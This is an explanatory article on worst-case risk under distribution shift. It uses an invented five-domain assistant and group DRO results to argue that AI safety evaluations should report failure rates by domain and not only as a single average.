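# Worst-case risk under distribution shift and the reporting of AI safety evaluations by domain

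## Average risk, domains and the mix a system meets in use

Worst-case risk under distribution shift measures how badly a machine-learning system can do when the inputs it receives in use differ from those its developers trained or tested it on (the distribution shift). Researchers in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a field on the border of statistics and operations research, define it as the system's average loss under the worst of a stated set of possible conditions, and they train models to keep it low. Much of their work concerns image classifiers and other narrow predictors. The measure matters for AI safety because companies that build general-purpose assistants often summarise a pre-release test in a single failure rate, which is an average over whatever the testers chose to include. A customer who uses the assistant for something else may see a very different rate. One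 remedy is to publish results separately for each kind of use, but whether the mathematics of DRO justifies this depends on some exact definitions.

### Loss, risk and safety evaluations

A loss is a number that scores one response. In the simplest scheme, a safe response scores 0 and an unsafe one scores 1. A grader can also use a scale, so that working instructions for a poison score higher than an insult. Risk is the expected loss on a given distribution of inputs, or the average loss over a very long run of inputs from that distribution. With scores of 0 and 1, the risk is the rate of unsafe responses.

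Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the expected loss as E_P[ℓ(θ; (x, y))], where θ is the model, x is an input, y is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss, and P is the distribution of inputs and answers. This expected loss, or risk, depends on both the model and the distribution. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is a search for the θ with the lowest average loss on the training data.

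A safety evaluation estimates a risk from a sample. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes how developers usually assemble prompts meant to provoke harmful output, score the responses, compare the scores with those of earlier models or a fixed threshold, and publish the outcome. They often publish it in a system card, a report on the properties and risks of an AI system. "Model card" is an older term, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies do not clearly distinguish the two in their documents.

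Kaur insists that the resulting harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers try to elicit harm, what they count as harm, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI reports error rates on a set of test conversations built around situations that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it cautions that these rates do not represent average real-world use.

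### One model, many averages

A domain is a named part of a system's use, such as coding or health advice, for which testers can report results separately. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain as the distribution from which the data come. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treats each domain d as a fixed distribution P_d, and the data as a whole as a mixture of domains with weights q_d that add up to one. Researchers in distributionally robust optimization (DRO) mostly say "group" instead of "domain".

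In a test set, the weights are the evaluation mix. In actual use they are the deployment mix. Testers choose the first and customers produce the second, so there is no particular reason for the two to agree. If r_d is the risk inside domain d, the overall risk under a mix q of k domains is

R(q) = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + q_k r_k.

The domain risk vector lists the failure rate r for each domain, and its largest entry is the worst-domain risk. An average failure rate is a weighted sum of these entries, and the weights depend on a particular pattern of use.

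An invented assistant with five domains will serve as the running example to illustrate this point. Its figures describe no real product. "Low-resource languages" are languages with little text available for training. "Web tasks" are jobs the assistant does as an agent, clicking and typing on websites by itself. Two deployers, a clinic and a firm that sells a browser agent, buy the same model.

| Domain | Failure rate | Share of all use | Contribution to the average | Clinic's share | Browser-agent firm's share |
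|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.4% | 50% | 0.20 points | 0% | 10% |
| Writing | 0.6% | 30% | 0.18 points | 0% | 0% |
| Health advice | 2% | 12% | 0.24 points | 90% | 0% |
| Chat in low-resource languages | 6% | 6% | 0.36 points | 10% | 0% |
| Web tasks as an agent | 20% | 2% | 0.40 points | 0% | 90% |
| **Overall risk** | | **1.38%** | | **2.4%** | **18.04%** |

The average failure rate is 1.38%, but the rate in the worst domain, web tasks, is 20%. Web tasks make up 2% of use and produce 29% of the failures. Together, web tasks and the low-resource languages account for 8% of use and more than half of the failures.

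For the clinic the sum is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%, somewhat worse than the headline figure. For the browser-agent firm it is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0.4% = 18.04%, about thirteen times the headline figure. The model is the same in both cases. Each deployer could have calculated its own figure from the vector and a guess at its own mix, but not from the 1.38% average alone. An assistant that failed 1.38% of the time in every domain would have the same average, but its failure rate would be 1.38% for both the clinic and the firm.

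The mix of prompts in an evaluation can also distort the headline figure. A tester with no information about use might well write the same number of prompts for each domain. The five rates then count equally, and the average is 5.8%, four times the figure under the assistant's real mix.

A benchmark average can also understate the risk. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic model of tools whose reliability varies from task to task, illustrates this with a bridge that has equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres long, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Gans concludes that users need to know how reliable the tool is at the task in hand, and that a benchmark average can be a poor guide to this. The benchmark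 understates the risk in his model because tasks fall more often into the larger gaps in the tool's knowledge, but this does not hold in general, as the 5.8% shows.

### Mix shift and within-domain shift

A mix shift is a change in the shares of the domains while each domain stays the same internally. Large mix shifts happen within a single product. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends in its chat and Cowork products, with less business correspondence and more emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The mix also changes more slowly, over months. In the March edition, Anthropic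 (2026) reports that coursework on Claude.ai fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Coding was meanwhile moving from the chat product to the programming interface, so the mixes of two products built on the same models were diverging.

The effect of such a shift depends on how much risk differs between domains. Suppose ten percentage points of the invented assistant's use move from coding to health advice. The average rises by 0.1 × (2% − 0.4%), from 1.38% to 1.54%, which few people would notice. If the same ten points move from coding to web tasks, the average rises to 3.34%. If all five domains had the same risk, changing the mix would not change the average.

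Within-domain shift is a change in the inputs inside one domain, or in the outcomes they lead to. The clinic's patients may ask about drug doses where the test set had questions about diet and sleep. Suppose that the failure rate on health advice, as the clinic's patients actually ask for it, is 5% and not 2%. The clinic's risk is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 6% = 5.1%, although its shares are exactly the ones it had planned for. In general, with primes for the new conditions, the change in overall risk splits into two sums over the domains:

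R′ − R = Σ (q′_d − q_d) r_d + Σ q′_d (r′_d − r_d).

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changes inside the domains. The clinic's figure of 5.1% is 3.72 percentage points higher than the assistant's headline figure of 1.38%. The mix accounts for 1.02 of those points, and the change inside health advice accounts for the other 2.70. With a published domain risk vector, the clinic could have anticipated only the part due to the mix.

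Jarvis (2026), in the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, explains how a model for chest X-rays may learn to associate an irrelevant marking on one hospital's images with a disease. The model could then miss the disease at a hospital that does not use the marking. Because the model reads only chest X-rays at both hospitals, a report that treats chest X-rays as a single domain would show no shift.

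Statisticians often divide distribution shift differently. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates a change in the inputs X from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, Y given X. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) likewise writes a change in average loss as one term for the shift in inputs plus one for the shift in outcomes. Where the input itself reveals its domain, a mix shift is an input shift that changes the weights of whole domains but nothing within them. Within-domain shift covers all other changes, including new kinds of question and old questions whose right answer has changed, as when a new guideline shows that medical advice once considered sound is dangerous. A deployer who has the vector of per-domain risks can correct for a mix shift with arithmetic, but a within-domain shift requires new tests.

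Anthropic's usage data give some evidence on whether deployments differ more in their mix of tasks or in what happens within the same tasks, though for quantities other than safety. In the June data, Anthropic rated how much autonomy users give Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and found a gap of 0.37 points between its coding agent and its chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. In the March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow tasks, and was about 4 with further controls. In both cases, most of the difference remained after allowing for the mix. These two comparisons prove little about failure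 rates, but they count against the assumption that deployments differ mainly in their mix of tasks.

### Three separate questions

An average is an appropriate way to report safety when its mix of domains is known and relevant. For example, a developer who must estimate the total number of unsafe responses across all customers needs R(q), not the risk in the worst domain. To estimate it, the developer needs either an evaluation mix close to the real one or separate domain results to reweight.

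A deployer whose use differs from the average, or a regulator considering all deployers, needs to know how badly the model can do under a different mix. Sagawa and colleagues note that models with high average accuracy can still fail consistently on rare kinds of example, so low average risk does not guarantee low risk under another mix. The worst-case risk also depends on which mixes are allowed. If any mix of the five domains is possible, the invented assistant's risk can reach 20% but no higher, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest value in it. If web tasks can never exceed a tenth of use, the worst mix is one tenth web tasks and nine tenths low-resource languages, with a risk of 7.4%. DRO researchers call the set of allowed distributions an ambiguity set.

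Both calculations assume that the tested domains cover the system's use. Koh and colleagues distinguish subpopulation shift, in which the test domains all appeared in training and only their proportions change, from domain generalization, in which the test domains are new. They also recognise hybrids, such as a domain that was present in training but very rare. The use that follows an evaluation can differ from it in the same ways. Suppose a third deployer uses the invented assistant 70% for coding and 30% for advice on tenancy law, which nobody tested. Coding contributes 0.28 percentage points to the overall risk. Tenancy law contributes anything from 0 to 30 points, so the overall risk lies between 0.28% and 30.28%, and measuring the five tested domains more precisely will not narrow that range.

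Kaur argues in general terms that a test in which no harm is observed bounds the harm rate under the test distribution Q but not under the deployment distribution P, because all the harm may lie in a region that Q almost never samples and P samples nearly all the time. Bounding the rate under P requires an assumption that links P to Q. To see how safe such an assumption might be, Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public corpus of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 among themselves, but only 0.057 and 0.055 against the real queries.

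That is a threefold difference, but it concerns ordinary users. A test made of attacks should look different from everyday chat, and it may still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur concedes this and knows of no large public corpus of real attacks that would show whether it does.

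## What bounded distribution shift means: four kinds of ambiguity set

An ambiguity set, or set of allowed distributions, is a way of stating the assumption that links the test distribution to the deployment distribution. The worst-case risk is

R_𝒬(θ) = sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; (x, y))],

where 𝒬 is the ambiguity set and the supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no risk in the set exceeds. If the real deployment lies in 𝒬, its risk cannot be higher than R_𝒬. If it lies outside, R_𝒬 implies nothing about it. A larger set covers more deployments, but its worst case is usually higher and never lower.

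*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so sets defined only by these two values always contain some implausible distributions. Later researchers mostly preferred sets built around a reference distribution. Unlike a researcher training a model, a safety evaluator works with a fixed θ and only has to calculate the supremum.

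In this comparison of the sets, the invented assistant's five failure rates r_d stay fixed and only the mix of domains varies. Domain d has share p_d of all use (the reference mix) and share q_d in some other deployment. If the ambiguity set contains only the reference mix, the worst case is the ordinary average, r̄ = 1.38%.

### Subpopulations above a minimum size

Suppose that a deployer's use resembles some part of current use, and that this part makes up at least a share α of the whole. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write this as p = βq + (1 − β)q′, where β is at least α and q′ is the mix of everything else. The condition is equivalent to a cap on every share:

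q_d ≤ p_d / α.

With α = 8%, no domain can grow to more than 12.5 times its reference share. The worst mix includes as much of the riskiest domain as the cap allows, then as much of the next riskiest, until the shares add up to one. Web tasks go from 2% to 25% and low-resource languages make up the other 75%, so the risk is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 6% = 9.5%. With α = 20%, the worst mix is 10% web tasks, 30% low-resource languages and 60% health advice, and the risk is 5.0%.

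These figures are tail averages, meaning the average risks over the worst-served 8% and 20% of use. In finance, the same quantity is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev developed a method for choosing investment portfolios with low CVaR.

At α = 8% and 20%, the cut falls exactly between two domains. At α = 10% it falls inside health advice, and the worst tenth of use consists of all the web tasks, all the low-resource chat and a sixth of the health advice. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) explains that CVaR is in general a weighted average of the loss at the cut and the losses beyond it. Here CVaR is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 9.5% = 8.0%.

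There is also a formula for the tail average that avoids any search over mixes:

tail average = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) Σ p_d (r_d − η)₊ }.

The number η is a threshold, and (r_d − η)₊ is the amount by which a domain's risk exceeds it, or zero if it does not. For any mix q in the set and any η, the risk Σ q_d r_d equals η + Σ q_d (r_d − η). Dropping the negative terms cannot lower this sum, and neither can then replacing each q_d by its cap p_d/α. The result is the expression in braces, so no mix in the set has a higher risk than that expression. The highest risk in the set equals the expression when η is the risk at the cut. For α = 8%, setting η = 6% gives 6% + (0.02 × 14%)/0.08 = 9.5%, as before. Mathematicians call the formula a dual form because it replaces a maximum over many distributions with a minimum over one number.

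This set has the advantage that α is easy to interpret. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest that an evaluator can often choose it from first principles or from a group that clearly matters. For data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, they set α to the share of the least represented race among patients aged 50 or over, which is 5%. As an alternative to choosing α, they fix the highest acceptable loss and look for the smallest α at which the tail average stays within it. If the highest acceptable failure rate for the invented assistant is 5%, the smallest α is 20%. Any part of its use that makes up at least a fifth of the total then has a failure rate of 5% or less, provided that the rates within the domains stay the same.

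### Divergence balls

A divergence ball contains every mix within a fixed statistical distance ρ of the reference mix. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, studied a large family of such distances, the f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(q, p) = Σ p_d f(q_d / p_d),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. A domain that keeps its share adds nothing to the distance. Different choices of f penalise growth and shrinkage differently:

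- Chi-squared, with f(t) = (t − 1)², gives Σ (q_d − p_d)² / p_d.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL), with f(t) = t log t − t + 1, gives Σ q_d log(q_d / p_d).
- Total variation, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, gives ½ Σ |q_d − p_d|, which is the total share that has to move between domains to turn one mix into the other.

Total variation has the simplest worst case. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves ten percentage points of use from the safest domain to the riskiest. For the invented assistant, this is the earlier shift from coding to web tasks, which gives a risk of 3.34%.

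For a chi-squared ball that is not too large, the worst case is the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation between domains. To derive this, write each new share as q_d = p_d(1 + u_d), so that u_d is the relative change in the domain's share. Both sets of shares add up to one, so Σ p_d u_d = 0. The chi-squared distance becomes Σ p_d u_d², which is at most ρ. The increase in risk is

R(q) − r̄ = Σ p_d u_d r_d = Σ p_d u_d (r_d − r̄),

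where subtracting r̄ changes nothing because the u_d average to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(Σ p_d u_d²) × √(Σ p_d (r_d − r̄)²). The first factor is at most √ρ, and the second is the standard deviation s of the risks between domains. Hence

worst-case risk = r̄ + √ρ · s,

as long as some permissible mix reaches the bound. The mix that would reach it has u_d = √ρ (r_d − r̄)/s, so domains grow or shrink in proportion to how far their risk lies above or below average. This is a real mix only if no share turns negative. The safest domain shrinks most in relative terms, so the condition is √ρ (r̄ − r_min) ≤ s, where r_min is the lowest risk in the vector.

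Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give this argument for a sample of n observations. They define the chi-squared distance with an extra factor of one half and use a radius of ρ/n, so their formula has √(2ρ/n) in place of √ρ.

For the invented assistant, s is 2.99 percentage points, so a radius of 1 gives a worst case of 1.38% + 2.99% = 4.37%. The table compares the mix that produces this worst case with the worst mixes for the two tail averages.

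| Domain | Failure rate | Reference share | Worst mix, α = 20% | Worst mix, α = 8% | Worst mix, chi-squared radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.4% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 33.6% |
| Writing | 0.6% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Health advice | 2% | 12% | 60% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Low-resource languages | 6% | 6% | 30% | 75% | 15.3% |
| Web tasks | 20% | 2% | 10% | 25% | 14.5% |
| **Overall risk** | | **1.38%** | **5.0%** | **9.5%** | **4.37%** |

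The share of web tasks grows sevenfold in the chi-squared mix, but coding and writing still make up more than half of use. The tail average gives the safe domains no weight.

The formula holds for this assistant up to a radius of about 9.3, where coding's share reaches zero and the worst-case risk is 10.5%. Beyond that it overestimates the risk. At a radius of 49 it gives 22.3%, which is impossible because no domain has a risk above 20%. A dual form in the 2018 paper by Duchi and Namkoong works at every radius. With the distance as defined here, it gives the worst-case risk as the minimum over η of η + √(1 + ρ) · √(Σ p_d (r_d − η)₊²). This resembles the formula for the tail average but squares the excesses over η, which gives extra weight to the very worst domains.

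### What a radius means in practice

A chi-squared radius limits the average squared relative change in the shares, with each domain weighted by its reference share. At ρ = 1, a typical domain's share can change by about 100% of its reference value. Few people can judge intuitively whether a future customer will stay within that limit, so it helps to calculate the distances for specific deployments, including the one from the previous section that uses the assistant for coding and untested advice on tenancy law.

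| Deployment | Risk | Chi-squared | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Clinic | 2.4% | 5.9 | 1.86 | 0.82 |
| Browser-agent firm | 18.04% | 39.5 | 3.27 | 0.88 |
| Web tasks only | 20% | 49 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 70% coding, 30% tenancy law | 0.28% to 30.28% | infinite | infinite | 0.50 |

The chi-squared distance from the reference mix to a deployment that uses only domain d is 1/p_d − 1, where p_d is the domain's share of the reference mix. This is 1 for coding, which makes up half of all use, and 49 for web tasks, which make up a fiftieth. A deployment that uses only a rare domain is therefore far from the reference mix by definition, even if the next customer is quite likely to specialise in that domain. The reference mix reflects current customers, and their low use of the model for web tasks does not make a firm that sells browser agents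 less likely to buy it.

A ball wide enough to include one deployment also includes much worse ones at the same distance. The radius must be at least 5.9 to include the clinic, and the worst-case risk at that radius is 8.6%, compared with 2.4% for the clinic itself.

It also seems hard to determine the right radius from a deployment. Measuring the distance requires the deployment mix, and anyone who knows the mix can calculate the risk directly from the domain risk vector. A ball is useful before the mix is known, but then the radius is a guess about customers who may not exist yet. A developer could use the largest distance among its existing customers, which in the example is the firm's 39.5. The worst-case risk at that radius is 18.6%, and a new customer with only web tasks would still be outside the ball.

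Ben-Tal and colleagues give a way to set the radius for a different problem, the chance that a sample misrepresents current use. They treat the ball as a confidence set for probabilities estimated from the sample. If the developer estimated the assistant's five shares from 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the formula in their paper would give a chi-squared radius of about 0.00095 at 95% confidence, and a worst-case risk of 1.47%. The distance to the clinic is more than 6,000 times that radius. With more data the confidence radius shrinks towards zero, but the distance to the clinic does not change. Duchi and Namkoong make the same distinction in 2018, and hold the radius fixed when the aim is protection against shift.

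They call how to choose f and ρ an important open question, and offer two heuristics for training. One is to split the training data into five groups by the value of the outcome, try several radii, and keep the model that does best on its worst held-out group. The other is to tune the radius on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation known to be harder than average. Both use variation within the available data as a stand-in for future shifts, which is reasonable if future shifts resemble that variation. Li and colleagues are more critical of distance-based sets in general, writing that researchers choose them for mathematical convenience and that the sets are often hard to interpret.

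α is easier to understand than a radius, but an exact link between the radius and the size of a subpopulation is difficult to establish, according to the 2018 paper. The paper shows that the worst case over a divergence ball is always a worst-case blend of tail averages at different values of α. For the invented assistant, a radius of 1 gives the same number as a tail average over the worst 23% of use, but with another risk vector the match would be at a different α.

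### Domains missing from the reference mix

The infinite distances in the last row of the table come from tenancy law, which has no share in the reference mix. The chi-squared distance divides by p_d, so any positive share of a domain with p_d = 0 makes it infinite. The same happens with KL, which takes the logarithm of q_d/p_d. No finite radius brings this deployment into either ball. Kuhn and colleagues give the general rule that if f(t) grows faster than in proportion to t for large t, as it does for chi-squared and KL, no distribution in the ball gives positive probability to anything that has zero probability under the reference distribution.

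For total variation, f grows only in proportion to t, so a new domain adds no more to the distance than its share of use. A radius of 0.1 then allows ten percentage points of use to move from coding to an untested domain, where the failure rate could be as high as 100%. The worst-case risk of the invented assistant rises from 3.34% to 11.34%. Almost all of that comes from not knowing the risk in the new domain, so the wider set mainly shows that somebody should test it.

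Swapping p and q in the chi-squared or KL formula also allows new domains, but it makes the distance infinite for any deployment that drops a reference domain. The clinic does no coding, so it would lie outside every such ball. Many DRO researchers restrict their sets to outcomes that the reference distribution includes, even when the chosen distance would allow others.

The restriction is tighter still when the reference distribution is a finite test set. Duchi and Namkoong's 2018 method centers the ball on the observed sample, so every distribution inside it is a reweighting of the same observations. For a safety test, those observations would be the prompts the testers wrote. A prompt with new wording has zero probability in all of these distributions, even if it belongs to a domain they tested thoroughly.

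### Wasserstein balls

Wasserstein balls allow for new inputs by measuring how far probability has to travel. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand to move from each place in one pile to each place in the other, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is the lowest possible average distance moved:

W₁(Q, P) = inf over plans γ of E_γ[d(z, z′)],

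where z and z′ are inputs drawn from Q and P, and d is a distance between individual inputs. A prompt that never appeared in the test can belong to a distribution in the ball if it lies near prompts that did.

If the risk changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, then no distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of P has a risk above R(P) + ρL. If any two different domains in the domain risk vector count as one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is the same as total variation. L is then 19.6 points, the largest difference in risk between two domains, and a radius of 0.1 again gives a bound of 1.38% + 0.1 × 19.6% = 3.34%.

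For prompts, the usefulness of the bound depends on the choice of d. Suppose d counts the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another. Deleting one letter turns "mg" into "g" and multiplies a drug dose by a thousand, so an answer that was safe for the first prompt may be lethal for the second. If one edit can move the failure rate from 0 to 100%, then L is 100 percentage points per edit. The bound is already 11.38% at a radius of a tenth of an edit per prompt. At one edit it exceeds 100% and is uninformative, and a clinic's questions differ from a test set by far more than one edit each.

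A distance based on meaning seems more promising, but it would need evidence that prompts with similar meanings have similar failure rates. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, are a difficulty because many of them succeed by rewording a request that the model refuses when it is stated plainly. The textual similarity scores that Kaur used to compare benchmarks with real queries could also serve as a distance, but that comparison does not connect similarity with the rate of unsafe responses.

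Computation is another obstacle. Duchi and Namkoong found the ability to handle new inputs appealing, but noted in 2018 that researchers could solve the resulting problems efficiently only under restrictive conditions. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues reports exact solutions for many linear prediction models, which are much simpler than language models.

### All mixtures of named groups

The group set needs neither a radius nor a distance between prompts. It contains every mix of a fixed list of domains, with any shares that add up to one:

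𝒬 = { Σ q_d P_d : q_d ≥ 0, Σ q_d = 1 }.

The possible mixes of five domains form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with five corners. At each corner, all use falls in one domain. The risk R(q) = Σ q_d r_d is linear in the shares, and a linear function on a simplex always reaches its maximum at a corner. Sagawa and colleagues use this fact to replace the supremum over infinitely many mixtures with the largest of a few group risks. For the invented assistant, this is the worst-domain risk, 20%. It doesn't depend on the reference shares p_d, so the rarity of web tasks today doesn't lower it.

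The group set's worst-case risk of 20% looks far more pessimistic than that of the chi-squared ball of radius 1. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless prefer group sets, partly because divergence balls can be overly pessimistic and contain implausible distributions. Their concern arises because DRO researchers usually define these balls over individual examples, so the worst case can put extra weight on individual failures. If each conversation with the invented assistant scores 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 11.7 percentage points between conversations, compared with 2.99 between domains. Over conversations rather than domains, a chi-squared radius of 1 gives a worst-case risk of 13.0%, and the tail average at α = 8% rises from 9.5% to 17.25%. At a radius of 49, just large enough to include the deployment that uses only web tasks, the worst case is 83%. A customer's use would reach that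 risk only if it consisted mostly of the conversations that failed in the test. The group set also includes the web-only deployment, but its worst case is 20% because it keeps the distribution of conversations within each domain fixed.

That gain in realism depends on assuming that no shift occurs within domains, which the larger ball does not require. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) offers one compromise by applying a minimum subpopulation size to the inputs only. The mix of questions can change in ways that nobody has named in advance, but the relation between questions and outcomes stays the same, so the worst case cannot be built simply by selecting unlucky answers to ordinary questions.

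One can also shrink the group set. The earlier example did this by capping web tasks at a tenth of use, which lowered the worst case to 7.4%. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of training a single artificial neuron, instead subtracts a penalty from the risk, equal to a constant ν times an f-divergence between the group shares and equal shares. With ν = 0, the worst case is the highest risk in any single group. As ν grows, the worst mix moves towards equal shares, where the invented assistant's risk is 5.8%, and not towards its actual use, where the risk is 1.38%.

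## Group distributionally robust optimisation and what its experiments showed

Group DRO is a way of training a model so that its worst-domain risk comes out lower. Earlier researchers had proposed it for shifts in labels and in data sources, and Sagawa and colleagues studied it in neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. The objective is

minimise over θ: max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ; (x, y))],

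where P_g is the distribution of inputs and answers in group g. Since the worst mixture of groups always puts all its weight on one group, this is the same as minimising the largest value of Σ q_g E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ; (x, y))] over all weights q. Every training example needs a group label, but the model does not need one in use.

### The algorithm

Training adjusts the model θ and the weights q together. Starting from equal weights, it repeats four steps:

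1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a fixed step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the model a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ(θ; (x, y)).

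Suppose the groups are the five domains of the invented assistant, the losses match its failure rates, and η_q is 0.1. If the model did not change, web tasks would have 59% of the weight after 100 draws from each domain, and over 99% after 500. In real training, as the model improves on web tasks, their weight grows more slowly, and another domain can catch up.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their gradual update avoids this instability, and its training time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

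### What the theory covers

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex in θ, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with no false minima. Let ε_T be the gap after T steps between the worst-group risk of the averaged model (the average of all the θ visited so far) and the lowest worst-group risk that any model in the family can reach. Then

E[ε_T] ≤ 2m √(10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T),

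where m is the number of groups, and B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the slope of the loss and the loss itself. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. With five groups and all three limits equal to 1, the formula guarantees an expected gap of 0.01 after about 26 million steps, though a real run may need far fewer.

This theorem is much weaker than a safety guarantee. It compares the trained model with the best one in the family, so if every model in the family fails on at least 15% of web tasks, the theorem is consistent with the trained model failing on 15%. It also assumes fresh draws from each group. Developers usually train on one finite dataset many times over, in which case the theorem applies to the loss on that dataset, not on new examples. The losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so there is no such theorem for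 them. Because the maximum covers only the named groups, the theorem implies nothing about an omitted domain, such as tenancy law.

Cao and colleagues write that most guarantees for DRO are still limited to convex problems. They have since proved one for a non-convex problem, learning a single artificial neuron with several groups and arbitrarily wrong labels. Their algorithm finds a neuron whose squared distance from the best one is at most a constant times the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error ε. The constant is greater than 1, and no fast algorithm can bring it down to 1 in this setting, even with only one group. The total number of examples needed grows roughly as Kd/ε² for K groups and d input dimensions, so each extra group requires about as much data as the first. This rate matches the best possible one for convex group DRO. Language models have billions of parameters,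 and it's not clear that a result about one neuron has any bearing on them.

### Perfect on the training data, poor on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, which they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model can score well by relying on the background. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The smallest group has 1,521 of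 the 206,175 examples.

The table gives test accuracy, so the worst group is the one with the lowest figure. "Strong penalty" means that large parameters were penalised much more heavily than usual. "Early stopping" means training for one pass through the images instead of 300 or 50, or three passes through the sentences instead of 20.

| Dataset and training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
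|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
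| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. These networks can fit nearly every training example. On CelebA, both methods reached at least 99.9% training accuracy in every group. When the loss is close to zero in every group, any weighted total of the losses is too, so reweighting the groups has almost no effect. The model still fails on new examples from the worst group because its generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance, is far larger there than on average.

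A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the model from fitting the training data perfectly, so it can no longer do well on every example. ERM then fits the rare group poorly. With a strong penalty on CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was only 40.4% even on the training data. Group DRO reached 93.4%, and most of this carried over to the test data. The gap between training and test accuracy still varied by group. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to be tuned, makes training focus more on small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

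The standard CelebA run is the most instructive for anyone who reports safety results. The algorithm reduced the worst-group training loss almost to zero, as intended, but the model was still wrong on 59% of new examples from that group. A developer could truthfully have said that the model had been optimised for its worst group, yet only a test on examples held out from training would show this error rate.

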